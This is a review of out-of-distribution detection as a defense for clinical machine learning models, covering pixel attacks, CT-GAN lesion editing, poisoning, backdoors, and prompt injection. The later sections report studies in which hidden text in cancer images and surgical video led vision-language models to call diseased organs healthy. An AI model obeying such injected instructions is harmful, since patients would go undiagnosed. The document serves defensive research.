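# Out-of-distribution detection as a defense against adversarial attacks on clinical machine learning models

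## Attack inputs, clinical models and out-of-distribution detection

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a family of methods for recognizing inputs unlike a machine learning model's training data. It usually serves to keep a model from making predictions on unfamiliar inputs that reach it by accident, like a chest X-ray sent to an eye clinic's software. Since 2021, researchers have also tried it as a security measure for clinical models, hoping that inputs altered by an attacker will differ enough from the training data for the detector to flag them.

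In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to detect diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes) severe enough to need a referral. They then changed the retinal photographs by at most 0.02 per pixel, which is about five of 255 brightness levels if brightness runs from 0 to 1. The photographs looked the same to the eye, but the network reversed its diagnosis, even where its confidence had been highest. Its average confidence rose from 90.4% on the original photographs to 100.0% on the altered ones.

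### From pixels to a diagnosis

A neural network works through an input in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, and researchers call the numbers at the inner layers features. For an input x, write f(x) for the features at the last inner layer. The final step is simple by comparison. For each class c (here "needs referral" and "does not") the network computes a weighted sum of the features, w_c · f(x) + b_c, known as a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

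P(c | x) = exp(w_c · f(x) + b_c) / Σ_k exp(w_k · f(x) + b_k)

The sum in the denominator runs over all classes k. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the probabilities are 88% and 12%.

These probabilities add up to 100% whatever the input is, and the formula has no outcome for "this is not a retina". According to *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), external-eye photographs, slit-lamp views and even chest radiographs end up in workflows meant for retinal photographs, and conventional diagnostic software may still return a probability for them. In the formula, the input affects the diagnosis only through the features, so an attacker changes the diagnosis by changing the features.

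### Evasion attacks

An evasion attack alters the input to a model already in use, not its training data. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definition. An attacker adds a change δ to a legitimate input x with the correct label y. The result, x + δ, is an attack input (most papers write "adversarial example") if the model gets it wrong and its distance from x is no more than a limit ε, called the perturbation budget. Most work on medical images measures distance by the largest change to any single pixel, so a budget of 0.02 lets the attacker alter every pixel by up to that small amount. The effects of random noise of that size would mostly cancel out, but an attacker chooses whether to raise or lower each pixel so that the effects add up.

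Picking those directions requires knowledge of the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attackers by how much they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and internal parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works internally, but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 of these queries. A black-box attacker can also train a substitute model, make attack inputs against it, and submit them to the real one. These transfer attacks often work, apparently because models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between classes.

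Five attacks recur throughout the literature on detection:

- FGSM (fast gradient sign method) works out for every pixel whether brightening or darkening it would increase the model's error, and shifts all pixels once, by the same amount, in the harmful direction.
- BIM (basic iterative method) repeats FGSM in smaller steps and clips the result to the budget.
- PGD (projected gradient descent) also takes repeated steps, and after each one moves the input back to the nearest point inside the budget. With a per-pixel budget it is nearly the same thing as BIM.
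- Carlini-Wagner, or CW, solves an optimization problem that trades the size of the change against its success in fooling the model. It is slower than FGSM and BIM and usually more effective.
- DeepFool treats the boundaries between classes as if they were straight, and looks for the shortest way across the nearest one.

In their usual form, all five are standard attacks, which are designed only to fool the clinical model, without accounting for any detector.

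### The early demonstration on three clinical tasks

Finlayson and colleagues built three classifiers, each modeled on a well-known published system. The classifiers detect diabetic retinopathy, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays, and melanoma on dermoscopy images (magnified photographs of the skin). All three started from the same ResNet-50 network, pretrained on everyday photographs. The team attacked each classifier with 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) and a perturbation budget of 0.02.

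They reported accuracy and AUROC. For a clinical model, AUROC is the chance that the model assigns a higher disease probability to a randomly chosen diseased image than to a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | Unaltered images: accuracy, AUROC | White-box PGD: accuracy, AUROC | Black-box PGD: accuracy, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy | 91.0%, 0.910 | 0%, 0.000 | 0.01%, 0.002 |
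| Pneumothorax | 94.9%, 0.937 | 0%, 0.000 | 15.1%, 0.014 |
| Melanoma | 87.6%, 0.858 | 0%, 0.000 | 37.9%, 0.071 |

An AUROC of zero means that every diseased image now ranks below every healthy one, which is far worse than guessing. The black-box figures are barely better for the defender. Vassilev and colleagues would call these attacks gray-box, because the attackers trained a substitute with the same architecture as the victim and so knew its architecture but not its parameters. The difference may be small in medicine. Finlayson and colleagues point out that nearly all successful published systems adapt one of a few standard networks, so an attacker could guess the architecture.

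The team also tested patches, small visible images that an attacker can place on any picture. A patch optimized against the model reduced AUROC to zero on all three tasks in the white-box setting and to 0.004 or less in the black-box setting. Patches cut from the image that the model scored as most typical of the target class lowered AUROC much less, to 0.828, 0.539 and 0.482. So pasting a convincing tumor onto a healthy picture isn't enough; the attacker has to optimize the patch. None of these classifiers was a product in clinical use, and the PGD attacks require someone who can edit the digital image before it reaches the model. The experiments showed that good accuracy on ordinary patients gives no protection against such an attacker.

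### A score and a threshold

One defense leaves the clinical model unchanged and checks inputs before they reach it. Dong and colleagues describe the most direct version as a classification task in which the defender collects legitimate and attack inputs, labels them 0 and 1, and trains a second model to tell them apart. This requires examples of attack inputs, and an attacker can use a method missing from the defender's examples.

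OOD detection promises a way around this, because in principle it needs only legitimate data. An OOD detector computes a detection score for each input and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. In this report a higher score means a more abnormal input, though many papers use a confidence score, where higher means more normal. The simplest score is based on the softmax output and treats an input as suspect if the model's highest class probability is low. In the attack on the retinal photographs, this score would rate the altered pictures as less abnormal than the originals, because the model was more confident about them. This is one reason why much of the work on attack inputs uses features instead.

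A medical image can be out-of-distribution without being an attack. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) lists seven ways an image can differ from the training data. It may come from another kind of machine, show another part of the body, show the same part from another view, be blurred or overexposed, follow another hospital's protocol, contain a disease absent from the training data, or belong to another group of patients. For example, a child's chest X-ray is out-of-distribution for a model trained on adults, and so is the X-ray of an adult with an implant if no one in the training data had one.

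To judge a detector as a defense one needs to count its successes and mistakes. Suppose, to invent an example, that 1,000 legitimate inputs and 100 attack inputs arrive:

| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack input | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate input | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, or recall, is the share of attack inputs that the detector flags. The false alarm rate is the share of legitimate inputs that it flags. If a detector flags 90 of 100 attack inputs and 50 of 1,000 legitimate inputs, its detection rate is 90% and its false alarm rate is 5%. Lowering the threshold for flagging an input raises both rates.

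Both rates depend on the threshold, so most papers lead with the AUROC, which does not. A detector's AUROC is the chance that it scores a random attack input as more abnormal than a random legitimate one. If three attack inputs score 9, 7 and 4 and three legitimate inputs score 8, 3 and 2, the attack input scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 78%. Guessing would give 50%. Finlayson and colleagues used the same statistic to measure how well a clinical model separates sick patients from healthy ones, so a low AUROC meant that the attack had succeeded. In the rest of the detection literature, it usually measures how well the detector separates attack inputs from legitimate ones, and a low value means that the defense has failed.

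*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) documents that some papers call the normal inputs "positive" and others call the abnormal ones "positive". This choice doesn't affect AUROC, but it changes what FPR@95, the popular false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, measures, so FPR@95 values from papers with different conventions aren't comparable. In the table above, 95% of legitimate inputs pass, so if legitimate inputs are the positives, FPR@95 is the share of attack inputs that also pass, which is 10%. If attack inputs are the positives, FPR@95 is the share of legitimate inputs flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of attack inputs.

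*OpenOOD* (2022) counts in-distribution inputs as positive, while its medical counterpart, *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), defines OOD inputs as positive. Yet *OpenMIBOOD* describes its FPR@95 as the false positive rate when 95% of the in-distribution data is correctly classified. With OOD inputs as positive, that rate would always be 5%, so the metric must actually count in-distribution inputs as positive, as *OpenOOD* does. It is safest to ignore the word "positive" and work out, for each paper, which inputs the detector flagged and which it missed.

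### One score for accidents and attacks

A detector might flag an attack input that looks ordinary to a doctor, because real images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. Nearly every random arrangement of pixels looks like static, and retinal images occupy a thin region called the data manifold. Moving along the manifold changes what an image shows, for example from a healthy retina to a diseased one. An attacker wants to change the model's answer without changing what the image shows. The intuition behind *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) is that such a change must push the image off the manifold.

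*Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) adds a reason why attackers would end up off the data manifold. A classifier's boundaries extend into regions where no training examples constrained them. An image that is far from any boundary along the manifold may be close to one in another direction, so an attack can cross it there with a smaller change. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) supports this explanation, finding that ordinary attack inputs, which are not restricted to the manifold, do leave it.

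If that is right, attack inputs and stray X-rays have something in common, and one detector might catch both. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) proposed a single detector for both kinds of input, observing that earlier detectors had been tested on only one or the other. Their method leaves a trained classifier unchanged and records where the features of each class lie in the training data. It then scores a new input by its Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class, which is the distance from the class average relative to how much the features vary in each direction. It does this at several layers of the network and combines the results in a weighted sum.

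The tests used small everyday photographs and pictures of house numbers. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes, the detector separated attack inputs from legitimate ones with an AUROC of 99.94% for FGSM, 99.57% for BIM, 95.84% for CW and 91.57% for DeepFool. The best earlier score, which measures how densely an input's neighbors are packed, reached 82.23% on CW and 88.51% on DeepFool. The method did similarly well on out-of-distribution images, with an AUROC of 99.1% when those images were house numbers.

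The claim that one detector works for everything needs qualifying, however. The formula is the same in each case, but the layer weights differ. Lee and colleagues fitted them on examples of what the detector was supposed to catch, which for attack inputs meant examples of the attack. When they fitted the weights on FGSM alone, the detector reached an AUROC of 93.90% on CW but only 78.06% on DeepFool. Fitting on FGSM also made the detector worse at finding out-of-distribution images, though how much worse depended on the datasets. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with images of house numbers, the AUROC fell from 99.1% to 95.5%, while for one trained on CIFAR-100 and tested with indoor and outdoor scenes, it fell from 98.2% to 82.3%. A defender who has no examples of an attack in advance should expect the lower figures.

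In *Out of Distribution Detection and Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Uwimana and Senanayake (2021) applied the same score to 27,558 microscope images of blood cells, half infected with malaria parasites and half healthy. They trained two common networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-18, and attacked them with FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and CW. AUROC was above 99% for three of the attacks and 83.56% for DeepFool. At a threshold that flagged 5% of legitimate images, the detector on VGG-19 caught all of the FGSM and BIM inputs and 98% of the CW inputs, but only 76% of the DeepFool inputs.

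DeepFool is the difficult case in both papers. A plausible reason is that it searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary and stops there, so the features are unlikely to become unusual.

The exact malaria figures should not carry much weight. The AUROCs for the two networks are identical to two decimal places although the other measures differ, which looks like a copying error. The DeepFool figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. A detector that passes 95% of legitimate images and catches 76% of attack inputs is right about 85% of the time on an even mix. Lee and colleagues defined detection accuracy as the accuracy at the best possible threshold, so it should be at least that high, but the paper reports 62%. The broad pattern matches the earlier results on everyday photographs and is probably sound.

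### Unusual is not the same as deceptive

The malaria study has a more basic problem than its arithmetic. Its OOD inputs were a second collection of malaria images, and it counted the detector as successful when the detector told these apart from the first collection. That is a reasonable test of whether the detector notices a change of source. But in a clinic, such images would come from real patients. A detector that flags them has found a natural shift, but it gives the same alarm as it would for an attack. Being unlike the training data and being made to deceive are different properties, and an input can have either one without the other.

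The opposite error, missing an attack input that resembles the training data, is more serious for security. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* showed that such inputs exist and that an attacker with an approximation of the data manifold can compute them. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* locates them near the boundary between two classes, where a small, natural-looking difference can change the classification. Clinical tasks may be vulnerable to these attacks because many of them divide a continuous scale into two classes. The retinopathy classifier of Finlayson and colleagues had to separate grade 2 and above from anything milder, and a photograph on the border between grades 1 and 2 could be altered enough to be misclassified without leaving the manifold. Specialists also disagree about such photographs, so human review would not reliably catch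 the alteration either.

Feature-based detectors may not even measure resemblance to the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that they instead measure whether an input produces unusual features in a network that learned its features for another purpose. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a Mahalanobis detector could flag dogs as OOD. Its AUROC was 53.7%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features did not record the difference. Larger networks had the same problem. On the harder test sets, even a classifier trained directly on the features of both normal and OOD images could not fully separate them, so no score computed from those features could have done so either. Where the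 features did contain the necessary information, discarding the irrelevant ones raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average, but the features useful for detecting one kind of OOD input were the wrong ones for another.

Li and colleagues wrote about natural images from new sources. Such an image can go undetected because the network's features happen to miss what makes it different, as when a dog passes as a cat. An attack input has to change the features, or the diagnosis would not change, so the defender always has something to detect. Whether the changed features look abnormal depends on where they end up. A standard attack pushes them across the decision boundary regardless of what lies on the other side, and they often land where no legitimate image's features ever did. They don't have to land there, however, and an adaptive attack, which takes the detector into account,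 searches for a change that reverses the diagnosis but keeps the features among those of ordinary patients.

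## Deciding which attacks the detector must catch

A detector that catches small pixel changes may be useless against someone who pastes a tumor into a scan. Before choosing a score, a defender therefore has to write down whom the detector should stop. Security engineers call this description a threat model. It records who gains from a wrong output, where they can alter the input, and what they know about the clinical model and the detector. Here is one for an invented screening program:

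- **Who gains:** an eye clinic that earns a fee for every patient an insurer's model approves for treatment.
- **Goal:** get approval for patients with mild disease, many times a year.
- **Access:** the clinic takes the photographs and uploads them, so it can edit any file before the model receives it.
- **Knowledge:** the clinic can guess the model's architecture, sees the result of each upload, and learns when the insurer rejects one.

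A password on the upload server won't stop this attacker, who is an authorized user. The defender can't count on keeping the detector secret either, because the clinic learns something about it from every rejection.

### Who gains from a wrong output

The most obvious motive for an attack is money. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011, and they describe three hypothetical ways altered images might add to it. If insurers required a model to confirm that skin surgery was necessary, a dermatologist could alter photographs of borderline moles. If regulators let a model measure whether tumors had shrunk, a drug company could alter chest scans. An insurer could make mildly diseased retinas look healthy to avoid paying for surgery.

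Other attackers want to hurt or frighten someone. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) imagine an attacker who adds signs of cancer to a political candidate's scan so that the candidate withdraws, or removes them from a patient's scan so that the disease goes untreated. They also suggest that an attacker could alter a few scans and demand a ransom from the hospital for revealing which ones.

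The attacker's motive affects how good the detector has to be. Suppose it catches 90% of attack inputs. A clinic that submits 50 altered photographs would trigger about 45 alarms, and a few might be enough to start an investigation. Someone who alters a single patient's scan has a one in ten chance of going undetected, which is a high risk if the patient has cancer.

### Where the input can change

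Hospitals keep scans in a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), a network that connects the scanners, a central server and the radiologists' computers. A quick search by Mirsky and colleagues found 842 PACS servers exposed to the internet. They also tested one hospital from the inside, with its permission. One night, after cleaners had opened the doors, they took 30 seconds to connect a small computer between a CT scanner's workstation and the network. They could then control the small computer from a waiting room about 20 meters away. A scan of a medical dummy crossed the network unencrypted, and within ten minutes they had the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members.

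Attackers can alter some inputs before they reach the hospital or after they leave it. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) point to scans that arrive on disc from outside imaging centers, and to browser extensions that could edit what a doctor sends to a commercial AI service. Whoever holds the phone controls the input to software that reads phone photographs, as does whoever types in a billing code or lab value for software that uses those. Wearable sensors add a wireless link that someone could intercept.

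A detector only helps if it examines the input after an attacker has altered it. If it checks scans as they leave the scanner, it will miss anything that malware changes later in the archive. An attacker can also interfere before the image is recorded. Finlayson and colleagues raise the possibility of an ophthalmologist sticking an optimized patch on the camera lens. The camera would then record the patch as part of the scene, so comparing the file with the camera's original would show no difference. The safest place for a detector is directly in front of the clinical model, where it can check the same data the model will use. Even there, it doesn't protect a radiologist whose viewing software contains the malware.

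### Pixel changes, patches and substituted pictures

Small pixel changes leave a faint pattern in the raw image that did not come from the scanner. They usually make the model's features unusual too, but less reliably if the attacker keeps the change minimal or designs it to evade the detector.

A visible patch is easier to detect. It must affect the features strongly enough to override the rest of the image, so both the raw data and the features should look abnormal. But legitimate images also contain foreign objects, such as rulers beside moles and metal markers on X-rays, and a detector trained on many of these may fail to flag a patch.

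Even an unskilled attacker can submit the wrong picture. OOD detectors were designed to catch irrelevant images, such as holiday photographs. A genuine photograph of another patient's melanoma is much harder to detect, because it is the kind of image the model was built to classify. Finlayson and colleagues note that retinas, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so software could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones. That check would catch a substituted picture but not small pixel changes, which leave the patient recognizable.

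### Added and removed lesions

Mirsky and colleagues built software that adds lung cancer to CT scans or removes it, without needing access to the diagnostic model. It uses two generative adversarial networks (GANs), each of which pairs a network that learns to produce fakes with another that learns to spot them. One GAN was trained on cancerous nodules to add cancer, and the other on tiny benign nodules to remove it. The software cuts a small cube out of the scan, blanks the middle, and uses one of the GANs to fill the gap. It then adds noise measured from the same scan, to hide the smoothness of the generated tissue, and pastes the cube back.

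Three radiologists read 80 scans without knowing that some had been tampered with. They diagnosed cancer in 29 or 30 of the 30 scans with added nodules, and found none in 26 to 28 of the 30 scans from which the software had removed it. A lung cancer model that had won a $1 million competition did no better, reporting cancer in all 30 scans with added nodules and missing it in 26 of the 30 removals. According to the paper's text, the model was fooled every time, but the paper's table shows that it still reported cancer in the other four removals. In a second trial, the radiologists knew about the attack and still could not reliably tell real nodules from fake ones.

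In a sense, the model worked correctly, because it was given a convincing image of a nodule and responded as it would to a real one. The features it computed should therefore resemble those of a genuine cancer patient, so a detector that uses those features has little evidence of the attack. Any evidence is more likely to be in the raw data, in the texture and noise around the edit.

*Back-in-Time Diffusion* (2024) tested whether several detectors trained only on genuine scans could find traces of tampering in six sets of altered CT and MRI images. One, an OOD detector, adds noise to an image, reconstructs it and measures the difference. Its AUROC ranged from 42% to 63%, close to guessing, probably because the added noise hid the traces. The paper's own method skips the added noise, applies a single denoising step and measures how much the image changes. Its larger version reached 81% to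 99% on added tumors but only 55% on tumors removed by CT-GAN, where no method exceeded 60%. The abstract's average of 96% for removals appears to exclude that set. The method also received a crop around the suspicious area, so it did not have to search the whole scan.

Detectors that learn from examples of tampering do better. *HexMIL* (Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector on scans altered by one generator and tested it on scans altered by others. Its average AUROC was 92.0%, compared with 82.9% for the best competitor, but all the scans were chest CTs from the same collection.

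The attacks have become easier too. *MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) used ten image editors that follow written instructions, including general-purpose ones, to add or remove disease in chest X-rays, brain MRIs and retinal photographs. Its trained detector classified 99.2% of images correctly. With four editors left out of training, accuracy fell to 93.9% on a test set that still included the six familiar ones, so accuracy on the unfamiliar editors alone could be lower.

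An attacker can also generate an entire scan. *The K-Space Signature* (2026) looks for fake MRI scans by analyzing their frequencies, because real scanners leave characteristic background noise. As with added lesions, this evidence is in the raw data, and training a network to diagnose disease doesn't require its features to preserve it.

### Altered records and hidden instructions

Changing a patient's potassium from 4.1 to 5.6 mmol/L replaces a normal value with a mildly high one that many real patients have, so no detector can find the change from the number alone. It might flag the value as inconsistent with the rest of the record, but only if the other values constrain it closely. Manipulated billing codes are even harder to detect. Finlayson and colleagues point out that an attacker could choose codes that are each truthful but together bring an unusually high payment. They describe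 "upcoding", the existing practice of picking the codes that pay most, as arguably already an attack on reimbursement algorithms.

Attackers can also hide instructions in the input of models that read text, which is called prompt injection. Clusmann and colleagues tested this on four vision-language models, which accept both images and text. They used images of confirmed cancers from 18 patients and added an instruction to describe the organ as healthy, sometimes as tiny or low-contrast text within the image. The instruction raised the share of lesions missed from 22% to 89% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking a second copy of the model to look for malicious content did not solve the problem.

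Models that interpret surgical video are also vulnerable. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested four models on 100 clips. Misleading text displayed throughout a clip reduced the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant model, from 80% to 50%. In a separate test on bleeding, the team disguised the text as ordinary device information. This hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-o4-mini-high did as badly as it had with the undisguised text. Real medical images often carry labels and device settings, so text is not suspicious in itself.

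Chatbots that give written medical advice have the same weakness. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026), injected text made three chatbots give unsafe recommendations 94.4% of the time. A Greek report on the study, in.gr's *Θεαματικά λάθη ιατρικής συμβουλής από πλατφόρμες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), gives the rate without injection as 3.7%. Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested, so the exact rates may no longer hold. OOD detection is also harder here because a hospital that uses a commercial model over the internet usually can't see the model's features.

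### What should look abnormal

The table gives the expected result for each kind of attack input. The entries for pixel changes and altered lesions draw on experiments, and the rest are mostly inferred from how the attacks work.

| Attack input | Abnormal in the raw data? | Abnormal in the features? |
|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes, standard attack | Yes, but faintly | Usually |
| Small pixel changes, detector-aware attack | Perhaps | Not necessarily |
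| Visible patch | Yes, unless it resembles a familiar object | Probably |
| Lesion added | Often, in texture and noise | Probably not |
| Lesion removed | Sometimes; barely with CT-GAN | Probably not |
| Wholly synthetic scan | Often, if scanner noise is missing | Probably not |
| Irrelevant image | Yes | Usually |
| Genuine image of another patient | No | No |
| Plausible lab value or code | Only in combination with other entries | Not necessarily |
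| Hidden instruction in an image | Perhaps, if the detector examines text | Unclear, and often not visible to the hospital |
| Hidden instruction in text | Perhaps, if it reads unlike a clinical note | Unclear, and often not visible to the hospital |

A feature-based OOD detector is a reasonable choice against standard pixel attacks, patches and irrelevant images. If the threat model includes lesion editing, the defender needs a detector that works on the raw data, preferably one trained on examples of tampering. OOD detection is the wrong tool for catching data swapped in from another patient or plausible but falsified lab values, so the defender has to check where the data came from.

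### When the attacker reaches the training data

Everything so far assumes that the detector learned what is normal from data no one had tampered with. An attacker who can add examples to the training set, an attack called data poisoning, can change what counts as normal. Suppose a detector uses one feature, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among legitimate inputs. An attack input with a value of 6 is six standard deviations from the average. If the attacker adds examples with that value until they make up 5% of the training data, the average moves to 0.3 and the standard deviation grows to 1.63, so the same input is only 3.5 standard deviations away. If the defender then sets the threshold to flag the most extreme 1% of the training data, the poisoned examples put that threshold at 6, and the attack input passes because it does not exceed it.

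A backdoor is a more selective kind of poisoning. The attacker adds a small mark to some training images and labels them all "healthy", so the model learns to call anything with the mark healthy while behaving normally otherwise. A detector fitted on the same images will treat the mark as ordinary because it appears in many of them. Refitting the detector on clean images may not be enough if it uses the model's features, because the model has learned to give marked images features like those of healthy patients. A separate detector fitted only on clean raw data might still catch the marked images.

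*Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* (Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat, 2021) advises hospitals to retrain a model on recent data when its performance drops. This is sensible, but if the detector is refitted at the same time, it can learn to treat attack inputs it previously missed as normal, which may give attackers another opportunity.

### The record of real incidents

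Neither the research above nor recent news coverage of hospital security documents a case of someone altering an input to fool a clinical model in use. Chen and colleagues write that manipulated scans are "not merely hypothetical", but they list what such scans could do without describing a case. The closest to a real attack is a test that Mirsky and colleagues ran in a working hospital, using a dummy as the patient.

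The incidents that make the news are data exposures and intrusions rather than attacks on a model. Zhang and colleagues note that ransomware and similar attacks on healthcare compromise millions of patient records each year. *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data* (Diaz, 2026) reports that an employee put patient data into an unapproved AI tool. *AI is on both sides of the firewall* (Lewis, 2026) also covers data risks and intrusions. These cases matter for the threat model because an intruder who can steal scans may also be able to change them.

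The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that no attacks have happened. Regulators and insurers may know of attacks that the news has not covered, and a successful attack would look like an ordinary wrong diagnosis. The hospital might be unable to tell the difference unless it had kept an untouched copy of the scan.

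## Measuring how far an image lies from the training data

To catch standard pixel attacks, a defender has to score how unusual an image's features are. Researchers have mostly tried four scores on medical images. Mahalanobis distance compares an image's features with the average for a class. Kernel density and local intrinsic dimensionality compare them with those of individual training images nearby, and Gram matrices record which features tend to be active together. All four use the clinical model's own features and leave the model unchanged.

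### The Mahalanobis detector step by step

The detector of Lee and colleagues needs a trained classifier and the images it learned from. A defender builds and uses it like this:

1. Run every training image through the network and record its features at a chosen layer. Many layers produce a whole grid of values for each feature, called a channel, with one value per region of the image. Average each grid into a single number.
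2. For each class c, average the features of its training images to get the class mean, μ_c.
3. Subtract from each training image's features the mean of its own class. Then measure how much each feature still varies, and how the features vary together. The result is a covariance matrix, Σ, which all classes share.
4. For a new image x, compute the squared distance from every class mean and keep the smallest.
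5. Do the same at other layers and add up the distances, with a weight for each layer.
6. Flag the image if the total exceeds a threshold.

In symbols, step 4 is

d²(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The Σ⁻¹ in the middle makes a given difference count for more in a direction where legitimate images hardly vary.

Suppose, to invent an example, that a network has only two features. Among images of diseased patients, the features have means of 4 and 0 and variances of 1 and 0.04, and they vary independently. The squared distance from this class is then

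d² = (f₁ − 4)² / 1 + (f₂ − 0)² / 0.04

A cut-off of 5.99 would flag about 5% of legitimate images of diseased patients if the features follow a normal distribution. Here are three images that the network calls diseased:

| Image | Features | First term | Second term | Squared distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (3.6, 0.1) | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.41 | Passes |
| Attacked | (4.5, 1.0) | 0.25 | 25.00 | 25.25 | Flagged |
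| Attacked | (4.1, 0.2) | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 | Passes |

The attacked image at (4.5, 1.0) is only about 1.1 units from the mean in Euclidean distance. A clean image at (5.5, 0) would be farther away, at 1.5 units, yet its squared Mahalanobis distance is just 2.25 because the first feature often varies that much. The attack is detectable because the second feature almost never reaches 1.0.

However, the features of the attacked image at (4.1, 0.2) are closer to the mean than those of many real patients' images. To catch this image, the defender would have to lower the cut-off to about 1, which would flag roughly 60% of legitimate images.

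Lee and colleagues shared Σ across classes because, if every class follows a normal distribution with the same covariance, the probability of each class given the features has exactly the softmax form that classifiers use. They tested the idea by assigning images to the class with the nearest mean, and this was about as accurate as the softmax output. Sharing Σ also requires less data, which matters in medicine. With 512 features, the matrix has 131,328 distinct entries to estimate, and it has no inverse if there are fewer training images than features.

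The method works best when the classes form separate clusters. Hong and colleagues describe a comparison in which the method was much worse at spotting unfamiliar kinds of image on chest X-rays, apparently because the X-ray classes overlapped more than classes of everyday photographs do.

Before measuring an image, Lee and colleagues also nudge its pixels slightly to bring its features closer to the nearest class. This usually moves legitimate images more than abnormal ones, which widens the gap between them. They tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, using pictures of house numbers as the abnormal images and a false alarm rate of 5%. Measuring at one layer without the nudge caught 54.5% of the house numbers. Adding the nudge raised this to 92.3%, combining layers instead raised it to 91.5%, and doing both raised it to 96.4%.

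### Kernel density

A class mean is a crude summary if the images of a class form several clumps, or a curved band. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* avoids it by comparing a new image with every training image of the class that the model predicts. If there are N of these, x_1 to x_N, the kernel density is

K(x) = (1/N) Σ_i exp(−‖f(x) − f(x_i)‖² / σ²)

where ‖ ‖ is ordinary distance and the Σ_i here is a sum over the training images. Each nearby training image adds almost 1 to the sum and each distant one adds almost nothing, so a low density suggests an attack. Take σ = 1 and just two training images. If they are 0.5 and 1 units away, the density is 0.57. If they are 3 and 3.5 units away, it is 0.00006.

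*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019) omits the minus sign from this formula. Without it, the density would grow with distance, and a training image 3 units away would contribute about 8,100 instead of 0.0001. The omission is almost certainly a misprint, since the sign appears in the 2017 paper from which they took the score, but anyone who implements the formula as printed will get meaningless scores.

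The defender also has to choose the bandwidth, σ. If it is too small, the density is concentrated in spikes around individual training images, and legitimate patient images that fall between the spikes look abnormal. If it is too large, the density is so smooth that attack inputs also look normal. Defenders usually choose the value that makes the training data most probable.

*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* also follows a few handwritten digits through a BIM attack. With each step, the density for the true class falls and the density for the wrong class rises, and the two usually cross around when the network changes its answer. The detector depends on the attack stopping short of the wrong class's dense region, because the density may not reveal an attack input that gets very close to it.

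### Local intrinsic dimensionality

*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) brought in a score that uses only the relative distances to an image's nearest neighbors. If the data lie along a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbors inside it. On a flat surface, doubling the radius quadruples the number. Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, estimates this rate of growth from the distances r_1 to r_n to the n nearest neighbors:

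LID(x) = −[ (1/n) Σ_i log(r_i / r_n) ]⁻¹

An image whose four nearest neighbors are at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 has an LID of 1.7, while one whose neighbors are at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 has an LID of 12.5. One would expect the second pattern from an image that lies off the data manifold, because it has no close neighbors and the nearest ones are all about equally far away. The detector computes one LID value per layer and must then combine them.

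Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found the score ineffective on everyday images and handwritten digits against transfer attacks, in which the attacker makes the attack inputs on a different network. An outsider who can't see a hospital's model would be likely to use this kind of attack.

### Gram matrices

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (Sastry and Oore, 2019) compares the class a network predicts with the activity in its inner layers. If the network classifies an image as a dog, but its inner layers did not respond as they usually do to dogs, the method flags the image as out-of-distribution.

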